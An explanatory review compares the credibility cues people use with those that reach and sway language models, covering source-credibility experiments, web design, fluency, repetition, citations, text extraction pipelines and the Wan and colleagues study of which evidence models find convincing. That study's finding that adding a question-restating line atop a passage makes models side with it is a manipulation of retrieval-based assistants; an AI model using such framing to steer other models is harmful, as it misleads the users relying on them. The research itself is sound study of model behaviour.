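# Credibility cues used by people and by language models

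## Credibility cues and where a language model meets a source

A credibility cue is an observable feature of a source or text that a reader treats as a sign of whether to believe it, such as a newspaper's name, a doctor's title, a tidy page layout or footnotes. People rely on cues because they can seldom check a claim themselves. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of reading for people. They search the web, choose among pages that disagree and write an answer, using a partly different set of cues. A model may never receive a page's logo, for example. Whether it reads a passage at all can depend on how closely the passage matches the wording of the question, though a careful person would hardly count that match as a reason to believe the passage.

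### What credibility is

Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, define credibility as believability. They stress that it is a perception, not a property of the person, object or piece of information itself, so a fraud whom everyone believes is credible. They report that most researchers divide credibility into two main parts. Trustworthiness is the perception that a source is well-intentioned, truthful and unbiased, and expertise is the perception that it is knowledgeable, experienced and competent. This division goes back to the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale, who ran experiments on persuasion after the Second World War. A source can easily have one without the other. People may see a pharmacologist on a drug company's payroll as highly expert but not very trustworthy, and an honest neighbour as trustworthy but not expert.

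Tseng and Fogg also sort credibility by what the perceiver bases it on. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, such as that friends tell the truth and car salespeople may not. Reputed credibility comes from third parties, through honors such as a Nobel Prize or the title of professor; on the web, readers often take a link from one site to another as an endorsement. Surface credibility comes from simple inspection, as when a page seems believable because of its visual design. The last kind comes from first-hand experience over time, as when a client has found a tax lawyer competent and fair. Tseng and Fogg called it "experienced" credibility, but it is now usually called earned credibility, the name used in Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology*. The book gives a web example of each kind: an address that ends in .org (presumed), an award from *PC Magazine* (reputed), a professional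 look (surface) and a year of consistently accurate information (earned).

Earned credibility is difficult for a language model to judge because it depends on past experience with a source. A person may remember that a site misled them last spring, but a model ordinarily carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software around it keeps notes. Its nearest equivalent is what it retained from training.

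Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 papers for *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* and note that credibility still has no single accepted definition across disciplines. They call cues "signals" and distinguish two kinds, a distinction that matters a good deal for models. Content-based signals, such as emotional appeals or partisanship, are in the text itself, while context-based signals, such as the web domain's reputation, the posting user's record and the number of shares, come from outside it.

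### Availability, weight and validity

Any comparison between people and models has to separate three things: whether a cue reaches the reader (availability), how much it changes the reader's judgement (cue weight), and how well it predicts that a claim is accurate (cue validity). Suppose that a hospital's logo makes people readier to believe a page about aspirin but makes no difference to a model's answer. The model may have received only the page's text, without the logo, or it may have received the logo and given it no weight. Giving it no weight may be good policy if swindlers freely copy hospital logos. These explanations call for different remedies, or for none.

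Suppose 80 per cent of health claims are accurate on pages with a named medical author, compared with 60 per cent on pages without one. The name is then a valid cue, worth 20 percentage points. A reader whose confidence rises from 60 to 95 per cent on seeing it gives the cue too much weight, and a reader who ignores it gives it too little. Too much weight can lead to what Tseng and Fogg call a gullibility error, in which someone finds a product credible when it is not, and too little can lead to an incredulity error, in which someone rejects a product that would have been useful. They observed in 1999 that schools and other institutions taught people to avoid gullibility, but that no outside group was working on incredulity.

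Availability and weight are easy to confuse even in research on people. Fogg (2003), in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, proposed that a reader must notice an element of a web page (prominence) and then judge it good or bad (interpretation). The element's effect on credibility is the product of the two, so if either is zero, there is no effect. He used this to reconcile two studies from 2002. In one, researchers asked people by telephone how much a site's privacy policy would affect its credibility, and the policy emerged as a key element. In the other, people visiting real sites almost never noticed the privacy policy, so it had virtually no effect. The telephone survey had measured weight, while the site visits had mostly measured availability. Fogg's theory has no term for validity because it explains what people come to believe, not whether they are right.

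A person can overlook a feature that is available on the screen, but a feature that software has removed from a language model's input cannot affect the model's answer at all. When the feature is in the input, noticing it and weighing it are difficult to tell apart. Experimenters usually add or change the feature and check whether the answer changes, which measures both together.

### Pretraining, retrieval and the input

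A language model first meets sources in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows more probable. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it maximises

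$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The training loss adds up one term per token, and none of those terms measures truth. A line from a medical journal is treated the same way as a line from a quack's blog. Models may still learn which sources are reliable, because they also train on what people write about newspapers, journals and hoaxes, and because recognizing the kind of document helps them predict the next word.

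Corpus builders traditionally select pages by rules that mostly test for tidiness. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which a program extracts the main text from each crawled page, filters drop pages by length, proportion of symbols and internal repetition, and a last step removes duplicates. A page can pass all these tests and still be entirely wrong. The filters are also crude. When Yu and colleagues had a separate language model judge 5,000 pages, it found 31 to 65 per cent of the pages that each rule dropped to be worth keeping. Some pipelines add a classifier that scores a page's educational value, which is closer to a measure of quality but still uses only the text. Removing duplicates reduces some of the repetition of a claim on the open web, but if a hundred sites have each put the claim in their own words, all hundred versions will probably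 remain in the corpus.

Pretraining stops at some date, and a model's recall of what it read is patchy. Many assistants therefore look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever selects documents, software places them in the model's input, and the model writes its answer with the documents in view. The retriever often works with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and the model that produces it has learned to give similar lists to texts on similar matters. If $q$ is the embedding of the question and $d$ that of a passage, the retriever can score the passage by the dot product

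$$q \cdot d = \sum_i q_i d_i,$$

multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. It passes on the passages with the highest scores. The publisher's track record has no place of its own in this calculation. A famous name can affect the score only if it occurs in the text and happens to shift the numbers.

The last place where a source can reach a language model is the model's input, the tokens it can draw on as it writes. The input contains the user's question, the retrieved documents and any labels a tool has attached to them. Two documents may contradict each other, or a document may contradict what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers call either case a knowledge conflict.

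In current products, retrieval and reading are no longer clearly separate. The documentation for Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which is for developers building on its Claude models, describes a workflow in which the model searches, picks the most promising results and then fetches those pages in full. So a model may choose its sources by their titles and addresses, much as a person does with search results, before it has read any of them at length.

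### One page on its way to a model

The health site Medical News Today published an article reporting that people who consume a lot of artificial sweeteners have a 13 per cent higher risk of cancer. Someone who opens it in a browser sees the site's name, address and general look before reading a sentence. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave language models the same article as part of a collection of web pages with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer.

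Wan and colleagues gave the models plain-text excerpts from web pages. A language model first turned each question into an affirmative and a negative statement, and Google's search service returned up to 20 pages for each statement. The program jusText extracted the raw text. The researchers ignored all visual features and did not explicitly include the page's address, publication date or headings. They then slid a 512-token window along the text in steps of 256 tokens and scored each window against the question by the dot product of their embeddings. They kept each page's highest-scoring window and discarded any page whose best window scored below 95. The remaining passages averaged about 365 words. Finally, a model received the question, one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and had to answer.

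Which credibility cues remained in the text was partly luck. Wan and colleagues print shortened versions of the sweetener passage and of a rival passage from the news agency Reuters. The sweetener passage keeps the 13 per cent figure, the name of an outside expert and his chair at Boston College. It also names the outlet, because one sentence mentions that the expert spoke to Medical News Today. The Reuters passage, as printed, does not identify Reuters. A model given only these versions could identify the health site but not the international news agency.

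Extraction programs make such cuts by rule. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) explains that jusText divides a page into blocks and classifies each as main content or boilerplate by its length, link density and share of very common words. This is meant to remove menus and advertisements, but it may well discard a list of references too, since that is also made of short lines full of links. Many sites put their "about us" page, contact details and corrections policy in menus and footers, so these may also be lost.

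| What a person sees in a browser | What usually remains in extracted text |
|---|---|
| Typeface, colour, spacing | Nothing |
| Layout | The order of the text; headings and lists if the converter marks them |
| Logo and pictures | Nothing, or the address of an image file |
| Address bar | Nothing, unless a tool adds the address as text |
| Menus and footers | Stray fragments |
| Links | The linked words, sometimes with their destination |
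| Byline, credentials, date | Present if they stand in the main text |
| Tables | Depends on the extractor |
| Wording and spelling | Present, unless the pipeline rewrites the page |

*Markdown for Agents*, an announcement by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, takes up 16,180 tokens as HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page, and 3,150 tokens as Markdown, a plain-text notation that marks headings and links with punctuation. Much of the difference is code that human visitors wouldn't have read either. The Markdown version opens with a description, a title and the address of an image, followed by the heading and the text.

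Extraction programs also make mistakes. The benchmark *WCXB* (2026) checked whether they kept snippets of wanted text and removed snippets of boilerplate. Trafilatura, which is widely used, kept 69.5 per cent of the wanted snippets. Resiliparse kept 74.5 per cent, but also kept 22.8 per cent of the boilerplate. Extraction is less accurate on discussion pages than on simple ones. *AICC* (2025) scored the overlap between extracted and correct text from 0 to 1, and Trafilatura got 0.73 on simple pages and 0.58 on forums and question-and-answer pages.

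The choice of extractor affects which pages a model learns from in pretraining. Li and colleagues ran the same web pages through three extractors and then through identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39 per cent survived with more than one. Extractors also differ in how well they preserve tables, and jusText generally removes them. When Li and colleagues trained models on pages rich in tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's text scored 11.9 on a test of questions about tables, against 3.7 with Trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText. A model can therefore see a page's claim without the table of figures that supports it.

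Newer pipelines also change the words. ReScraper, a small model that Yu and colleagues built, extracts a page's main text and then keeps it, removes noise from it, rewrites it or deletes it. It learned to rewrite pages that have some educational content but are too noisy to fix by cutting. Rewriting makes sense if the goal is to save information, but it can turn a clumsy, error-strewn page into fluent prose. A model trained on that prose is not exposed to the bad spelling that might have put a human reader on guard.

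### What search tools and screenshots put back

Wan and colleagues withheld the address and date of each source, which some products now give the model. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each result includes the page's address, title and content, and the date of the site's last update. Fetching a page also returns its address and title along with plain text. A model using these tools can see the name of the source, and experiments would have to test whether the name influences it. A study that withholds the address can show how a model responds to wording, but not whether the same model would have deferred to a well-known site.

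Developers can also restrict or filter sources before the model reads them. Anthropic's search tool accepts either a list of domains to allow or a list to block, and in newer versions the model can write code that filters the results before they reach its input. Such a filter might drop a funding disclosure at the end of an article because it is not relevant to the question.

Wan and colleagues left out visual features because most leading models of the time took no visual input, but many now do. Models that operate a computer for a user often work from screenshots, which show typeface, layout and logo. The address bar appears only if the screenshot includes the whole browser window, and a picture of a link doesn't show where it leads. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* partly addresses this by giving the model references to elements of the page, so it can follow a link without first finding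 it in a screenshot.

Screenshots also lose fine detail, because the software shrinks any image that exceeds the model's size limit. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives that limit as 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 megapixels in total for one generation of its models, and 2,576 pixels and 3.75 megapixels for the later Opus 4.7. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a very high-resolution screen becomes about 5 pixels wide in a 1,280 by 720 image, and a verification badge or a small "sponsored" label would shrink in the same proportion.

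## What people go by when they judge a source

The surest way to measure how much weight people give a cue is to change only that cue. Hovland and Weiss (1951) did this with the name of a source in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles on current disputes, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Each article came in a "yes" and a "no" version with essentially the same facts, and ended with the name of a source that most students trusted or one that most didn't. The submarine article named either Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. In a survey five days earlier, 93.7 per cent of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3 per cent for *Pravda*.

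Sixty-one students attended the survey, the reading and a follow-up four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss calculated the net shift in opinion by counting the opinions that moved toward an article's conclusion and subtracting those that moved away. Straight after the reading, the net shift was 23.0 per cent of cases under trusted names and 6.6 per cent under distrusted ones. For the article on submarines, it was 36 per cent with Oppenheimer's name and zero with *Pravda*'s. For the article on the future of cinemas, the distrusted source, a movie-gossip columnist, moved slightly more readers than *Fortune* magazine, though only about 30 students read each version.

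The students learned about as much from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted, answering 3.26 and 3.36 of four factual questions correctly. The source's name did affect whether they accepted an article's conclusion, but their earlier opinions mattered about as much. Among students who already agreed with an article, 71.7 per cent thought the facts justified its conclusion when it was attributed to a trusted source, and 51.2 per cent when it was attributed to a distrusted one. Among students who did not already agree, the figures were 50.0 and 36.7 per cent.

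After four weeks, trusted sources no longer had an advantage. Their net shift in opinion had fallen by 10.7 points to 12.3 per cent, while that of distrusted sources had risen by 7.4 points to 14.0 per cent. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that a distrusted name gives people a reason to reject an argument, but that with time they remember the argument without thinking of the name. Among students who had not shared a distrusted source's view, the proportion who could recall its name fell from 93.4 to 55.3 per cent. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested the explanation in 1953 by reminding people of the source at the later session, and the difference between trusted and distrusted sources returned.

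Hovland and Weiss noted that every article the students read had a source's name on it, so the experiment can't show whether Oppenheimer's name made the argument more convincing or *Pravda*'s made it less so. They leaned toward the second explanation.

### How a page looks

A website offers dozens of credibility cues, whereas a printed booklet offers few besides the name. *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo et al., 2002) examined which ones people notice. Each of 2,684 people evaluated two live sites on a similar subject, out of 100 sites in ten categories, and could write comments on their credibility. The researchers sorted 2,440 comments by what they mentioned, which could be several things per comment.

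| What the comment mentioned | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Visual design | 46.1% |
| Structure of the information | 28.5% |
| Focus of the information | 25.1% |
| Motive of the company | 15.5% |
| Accuracy of the information | 14.3% |
| Name recognition and reputation | 14.1% |
| Advertising | 13.8% |
| Bias | 11.6% |
| Tone of the writing | 9.0% |
| Who runs the site | 8.8% |
| Past experience with the site | 4.6% |
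| Affiliations | 3.4% |

People mentioned design most often for finance sites (54.6 per cent) and less often for news sites (39.6 per cent) and nonprofits (39.4 per cent). In a parallel study, 15 health and finance specialists looked at the same sites in their own fields. They cared far less about looks and more about the breadth, depth and quality of the information.

Fogg's prominence-interpretation theory partly explains the result, because a site's appearance is the one feature every visitor notices. According to Metzger and Flanagin's *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online* (2015), Fogg's team also argued that people spend so little time on any one site that they develop quick ways of judging it. A blog post of the time, *Study links Web design with credibility*, quotes another explanation from the team's report: "looking good is often interpreted as being good".

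The 46.1 per cent is a share of comments, and people comment on what they notice and think worth writing down. A customer may write that a bank's site looks professional but trust the bank because it has held her savings for ten years. To measure the effect of appearance, researchers have to change the design and keep the words the same. David Robins and Jason Holmes did this in 2008, in *Aesthetics and Credibility in Web Site Design*, and people judged the same content more credible in the more attractive version. So appearance does have some effect, but the Stanford percentages don't measure how much.

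### Six shortcuts

Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010), in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, held focus groups with 109 people and identified six rules of thumb in what they said. Metzger and Flanagin later explained each of them:

- Reputation: people favour a source whose name they recognise over one they have never heard of.
- Endorsement: they believe what others believe, whether the others are friends or a crowd of strangers leaving ratings.
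- Consistency: they accept a claim once a second, independent source agrees with it, and stop looking.
- Self-confirmation: they find information credible if it fits what they already think, however well or badly someone has argued it.
- Expectancy violation: a site that surprises them unpleasantly, with typing errors or a demand for needless personal details, loses their trust at once.
- Persuasive intent: they distrust anything that seems to be selling, such as a page with advertising where they expected none.

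The Yale students readily judged conclusions they agreed with to be "justified", which looks like self-confirmation, though the term came decades later. The consistency rule is hard for readers to apply well, because three sites that agree may all have copied one press release.

Metzger and Flanagin describe research in which people gave more weight to cues that are hard to fake. Customer reviews predicted trust in an online shop better than the shop's reputation or its assurance seals, both of which the shop can control more easily. On Facebook, friends' comments on a person's profile affected judgements of the person's looks more than the person's own words did.

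Dual-process theories hold that people evaluate information carefully when they have both the motivation and the ability, and otherwise go by surface features. Someone choosing a cancer treatment will evaluate sources more carefully than someone looking up a band. Metzger and Flanagin report that people who know a subject use more cues and rely less on a site's visual appeal. By contrast, in an experiment with children, those who saw a page with advertising and no named source rated it the most credible of all, even though many of them thought the advertiser had written it.

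It is hard to learn how often people check sources by asking them. In a survey of 3,991 American adults, double-checking facts and looking at other sites were among the most common careful methods people reported. Yet in other studies, internet users said they verified information only "rarely" to "occasionally", and they preferred whichever method took the least effort. The six shortcuts come from focus groups, which also rely on what people say about themselves, so they are better evidence of which rules people have than of how strongly each rule influences them.

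### Legibility and typeface

Some cues may influence readers who never mention them. One is processing fluency, the ease with which a person reads or takes in a statement. Many psychologists think people partly mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. The lettering was either easy to read (blue or red) or harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easier ones true significantly more often.

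The effect of text contrast on how true a statement seems was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments to test whether a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several that were hard. People read high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did change the ease of reading, but neither the contrast nor the sudden switch affected how true people thought the statements were. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

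The film-maker Errol Morris tested typefaces on a much larger audience. In 2012 he published a quiz on the *New York Times* website, presented as a test of whether readers were optimists or pessimists. It quoted a passage by the physicist David Deutsch claiming that we live in an era of unprecedented safety, and asked whether the claim was true and how sure the reader was. Each reader saw the passage in one of six typefaces, chosen at random: Baskerville, Computer Modern, Georgia, Helvetica, Trebuchet or Comic Sans. About 45,000 people answered. Baskerville, an eighteenth-century book face, drew the most agreement. The psychologist David Dunning, who helped Morris with the analysis, put its advantage at about 1.5 per cent.

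Ease of reading is an unlikely explanation, since Georgia and Helvetica are at least as easy to read on a screen. Baskerville may simply look more formal, which would make it the same kind of cue as a professional page design. The result comes from one passage and one newspaper's readers, and a typeface that suits Deutsch's prose might not make a recipe more credible.

Another claim popular around the same time was that an ugly or faint font makes people think harder, which would protect them from being fooled. Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave 40 Princeton students three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Among those who read the puzzles in a clear font, 90 per cent got at least one wrong, compared with 35 per cent of those who read them in a faint font. Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math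 Problems*, pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect. The puzzles measured reasoning, not belief, so this result doesn't directly refute Reber and Schwarz, but it removes one of the best-known reasons to expect typography to have large effects on judgement.

### Repetition

Repetition is a far better-established cue. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) asked students to rate the validity of 60 plausible statements, some true and some false, on each of three occasions two weeks apart. *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes one of the false ones, that divorce is found only in technically advanced societies. Twenty statements appeared on all three occasions, and their average rating on a seven-point scale rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7. Ratings of the statements that appeared only once stayed roughly level. The tendency to rate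 a statement as truer after encountering it before is called the illusory truth effect.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and corrected for this. After the correction, the effect was 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. That is small by the usual conventions, but nearly three times the effect Reber and Schwarz got from coloured lettering.

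A reviewer of the meta-analysis objected, in the journal's published *Peer Review File*, to the inference that familiarity of meaning matters more than ease of seeing. Faint lettering and repetition may differ in how much they change the reader's sense of ease. Until someone matches them on that, comparing these two manipulations can't show which kind of fluency matters more.

The usual explanation of the effect is fluency. A statement is easier to take in the second time, and people read the ease as a sign of truth. Experimenters can reverse the effect by teaching people to associate ease with falsehood, which supports this account. Referential theory offers another explanation, compatible with the first. A statement activates concepts in memory, and repeating it strengthens the links between them, so the statement seems more coherent the next time. Both accounts predict that a paraphrase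 will work as well as the original wording. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, although only 16 of their 366 effect sizes came from paraphrases.

Knowledge does not fully protect people from the effect of repetition. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) tested falsehoods such as the statement that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition raised the truth ratings even of falsehoods that a later quiz showed people had the knowledge to reject. Fazio and colleagues proposed a model in which people consult their knowledge only when fluency gives them no cue. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) re-examines that model. Ye and colleagues note, however, that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, and its average effect on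 news headlines was only 0.17.

The illusory-truth effect depends heavily on what people do when they first see a statement. It averages 0.47 if they only read the statement and 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, if they have to judge whether it is true. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* also reports that the effect disappears when people focus on accuracy, whether they had seen much advertising or little.

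Studies disagree more about warnings. Across studies, Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from telling people in advance that some statements would be false. But *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) found that warnings weakened the effect of repetition by making people more sceptical as they took in the statements. The findings may differ because, as Ye and colleagues suggest, a warning adds little when people already have to judge truth when they first see a statement, as they did in many of the studies.

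Knowing that a source is unreliable can more than cancel the effect of repetition on belief. When experimenters marked the source of a statement as unreliable at first exposure, for instance by saying that everything in a female voice was false, people later rated the repeated statements 0.73 standard deviations less true than new ones. That figure rests on 16 effect sizes, and real sources are rarely labelled so plainly. The effect also depends on memory. Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci (1992) used voices that participants knew to be honest or lying, and found that familiarity raises belief automatically, while remembering who said something takes effort. People can discount a statement if they remember that a liar made it, but if they forget, it still seems familiar. Hovland and Weiss had proposed something similar for *Pravda*.

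In *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media*, Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026) tested how repetition and like counts affect whether people judge a statement to be true. Their 165 participants first rated plain statements for interest. After a five-minute break, they judged the truth of a mixture of old and new statements laid out as Instagram posts. Repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by almost seven and made people more confident in their answers. Half the participants saw a like count on each post, either 500 to 2,000 or 20,000 to 80,000. Showing likes did not weaken the effect of repetition. A low count reduced the odds of a "true" answer by about a quarter, mostly for statements that people hadn't seen before.

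Repetition was plainly the stronger cue here, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers chose statements that hardly anyone could know to be true or false, and people judged them soon after reading them. The popularity cue may also have been weak, since a post with 500 likes isn't obviously unpopular.

### Tone and references

Tone came up in 9.0 per cent of the Stanford comments and bias in 11.6 per cent, so people do notice how a text addresses them. In *Hot Topics in Science Communication*, Lukas König and Regina Jucks (2019) varied the tone of a speaker in a scientific debate. Readers found the speaker less trustworthy and the information less credible when the language was aggressive rather than neutral.

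Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis found that a message is more persuasive if it raises opposing arguments and answers them than if it ignores them. Outside advertising, a message that mentions opposing arguments without answering them is somewhat less persuasive than one that ignores them. So an encyclopedia's even-handed tone may make readers respect the writer more without making any particular claim more convincing.

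References are a cue that readers could check, at least in principle. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built a question-answering site where 303 people each asked ten questions of their choice. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the site cut to three sentences. Depending on the group, an answer carried no citations, one or five, shown as bracketed numbers that revealed a web address when hovered over. Some people got pages that a Google search had returned for the answer, while others got addresses left over from earlier participants' questions. The site looked for the valid citations after ChatGPT had written the answer, so even those were not the answer's sources.

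People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations earned lower ratings than valid ones, but Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust compared with none. People checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (just under 10 per cent), so most of the time they were responding to a bracketed number rather than to the source itself.

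Answers that people checked received lower ratings, but this doesn't show that checking reduces trust, because nobody was assigned to check and people who already doubted an answer had more reason to do so. Ding and colleagues had predicted the link on those grounds, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. Among the checked answers, those with random citations averaged 7.55 and those with no citations averaged 7.73, a difference well within chance. Irrelevant references therefore seem not to have increased trust among people who checked.

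Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, got a similar result from a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of the US population. Links and citations increased people's trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented.

### Text that a machine may have written

Readers of AI-written text also judge whether a person wrote it, and most do so poorly. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 4,600 people whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, lodging and job sites. Participants did little better than chance. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, all of which a language model easily produces.

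Practice helps people a great deal in recognising AI-generated text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025), in *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, gave 300 articles to five people who often used language models for writing. The five's majority vote was wrong on only one article. They went by formulaic sentences and words that models use often, and by qualities that are harder to define, such as formality, originality and clarity. These readers had come to treat a smooth, formal style as a warning sign, though it might elsewhere pass for professional writing.

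People believe some kinds of text less when they think a machine wrote them, but not others. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labelled "AI-generated", even if the headlines were true or a human had written them. The label "false" lowered ratings about three times as much. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Over 90 per cent of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the labels. The label may have mattered only for headlines because a headline gives readers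 little to go on except its source, whereas an argument gives them reasons. But the articles in Hovland and Weiss's booklet gave reasons too, and the named source still made a large difference. It may instead be that people distrust "AI" less than those students distrusted *Pravda*.

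## The view that models follow relevance and overlook style

People comment on a site's design, trust answers that carry footnotes and trust aggressive prose less. On one view, language models do little of this, and when they answer from documents, they rely mostly on how directly each document addresses the question and hardly at all on whether the author cites research or sounds fair. The main evidence is an experiment in which Wan and colleagues gave models web pages with opposite answers. They tested LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, Claude Instant and GPT-4, which all date from 2023, so the result describes models of that time.

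### How a passage wins

To find questions on which real web pages disagree, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions in categories from oncology to web design. Examples include whether electric cars are really green and whether older people need less sleep. Two models then labelled which answer each retrieved passage supported, and the researchers kept only passages whose two labels matched. They also dropped any passage that the model under test interpreted differently, so each model had its own set of questions and passages. The set for LLaMA-2 contained 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

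A passage's win-rate is the share of its pairings with opposing passages in which the model's answer sides with it. For a question $q$ and a passage $p_{\text{yes}}$ that supports "yes", it is

$$\mathrm{WR}(p_{\text{yes}}, q) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}}, p, q) = \text{yes}]\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}$ is the set of passages that support "no", and $f$ is the model's answer after reading the pair. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if that answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the opposing passages. Wan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and required at least five different opposing passages for each passage.

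Suppose a model is asked whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and the Medical News Today article that supports "yes" is paired with each of six opposing passages, in both orders. If the model answers "yes" in nine of the twelve trials, the article's win-rate is 0.75. One of the opposing passages is the Reuters passage, which relies on spokespeople for the sweetener and soft-drink industries, while the Medical News Today article reports a large observational study. A reader alert to persuasive intent might discount the spokespeople. The win-rate measures how often the model sided with the article, but finding out why takes further tests.

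### Correlations and edits

Wan and colleagues first looked for features that winning passages share. Neither reading difficulty, calculated from sentence and word length, nor the number of different words correlated with win-rate in any model. Positive sentiment had a small effect that varied between models. The similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question correlated strongly with win-rate in every model except GPT-4. The length of the longest run of words that a passage shared with the question also correlated with win-rate, but more weakly. The GPT-4 analysis used only 38 passages, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models, which is too few to show whether a stronger model relied less on relevance.

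A passage that closely matches the question may also be better in other ways, for instance because it reports a study of that question. Wan and colleagues therefore edited the passages that supported "yes" and measured how the win-rate changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

Some edits changed the style of the passage. Claude Instant added scientific references or background information, or rewrote the passage to sound more objective, technical or confident. Another edit added the name and phone number of an invented author. Compared with the control, these changes had a neutral or negative effect on the win-rate. Edits that made the passage more relevant to the question raised the win-rate significantly. The simplest of these put "The following text is about the question:" at the top, followed by the question.

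For the aspartame article, that sentence would give a human reader no evidence and no indication of which answer the article supports. The rest of the text is unchanged, so a better argument can't explain the gain. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because a change with no bearing on whether a claim is true made models more likely to accept it, while references to research did not.

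*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also found that models can prefer text written to fit the question. In this study, models wrote passages from a question and its correct answer. GPT-3.5 named such a passage as its main reference in 86 per cent of cases on one set of questions and 75 per cent on another. LLaMA-2 did so in only 38 and 57 per cent, so the preference was not universal. Each test used only 100 passages.

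Some of the other edits by Wan and colleagues are harder to interpret. For one relevance edit, they added a sentence that made the passage's answer obvious, and for another they told Claude Instant to emphasise the sentences that answered the question. Both edits made the passage clearer as well as more relevant. The objective rewriting could also weaken a claim. In one printed example, a writer calls landline phones "probably more secure than a cell phone", and the rewritten version says they "may offer more secure communication". If such a passage lost, the cause could be the weaker claim rather than the neutral tone. The instruction to add references supplied none, so Claude Instant had to come up with them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people put more trust in answers with random citations, and the models that ignored Claude Instant's references did no worse than those people.

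### Ratings that don't match choices

Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate each passage's credibility from one to five. The ratings correlated only weakly with the win-rates. People similarly said websites' privacy policies were important when asked by telephone, but ignored them on real sites. For a model, the two tasks also differ in form, since it rates passages one at a time but chooses between two.

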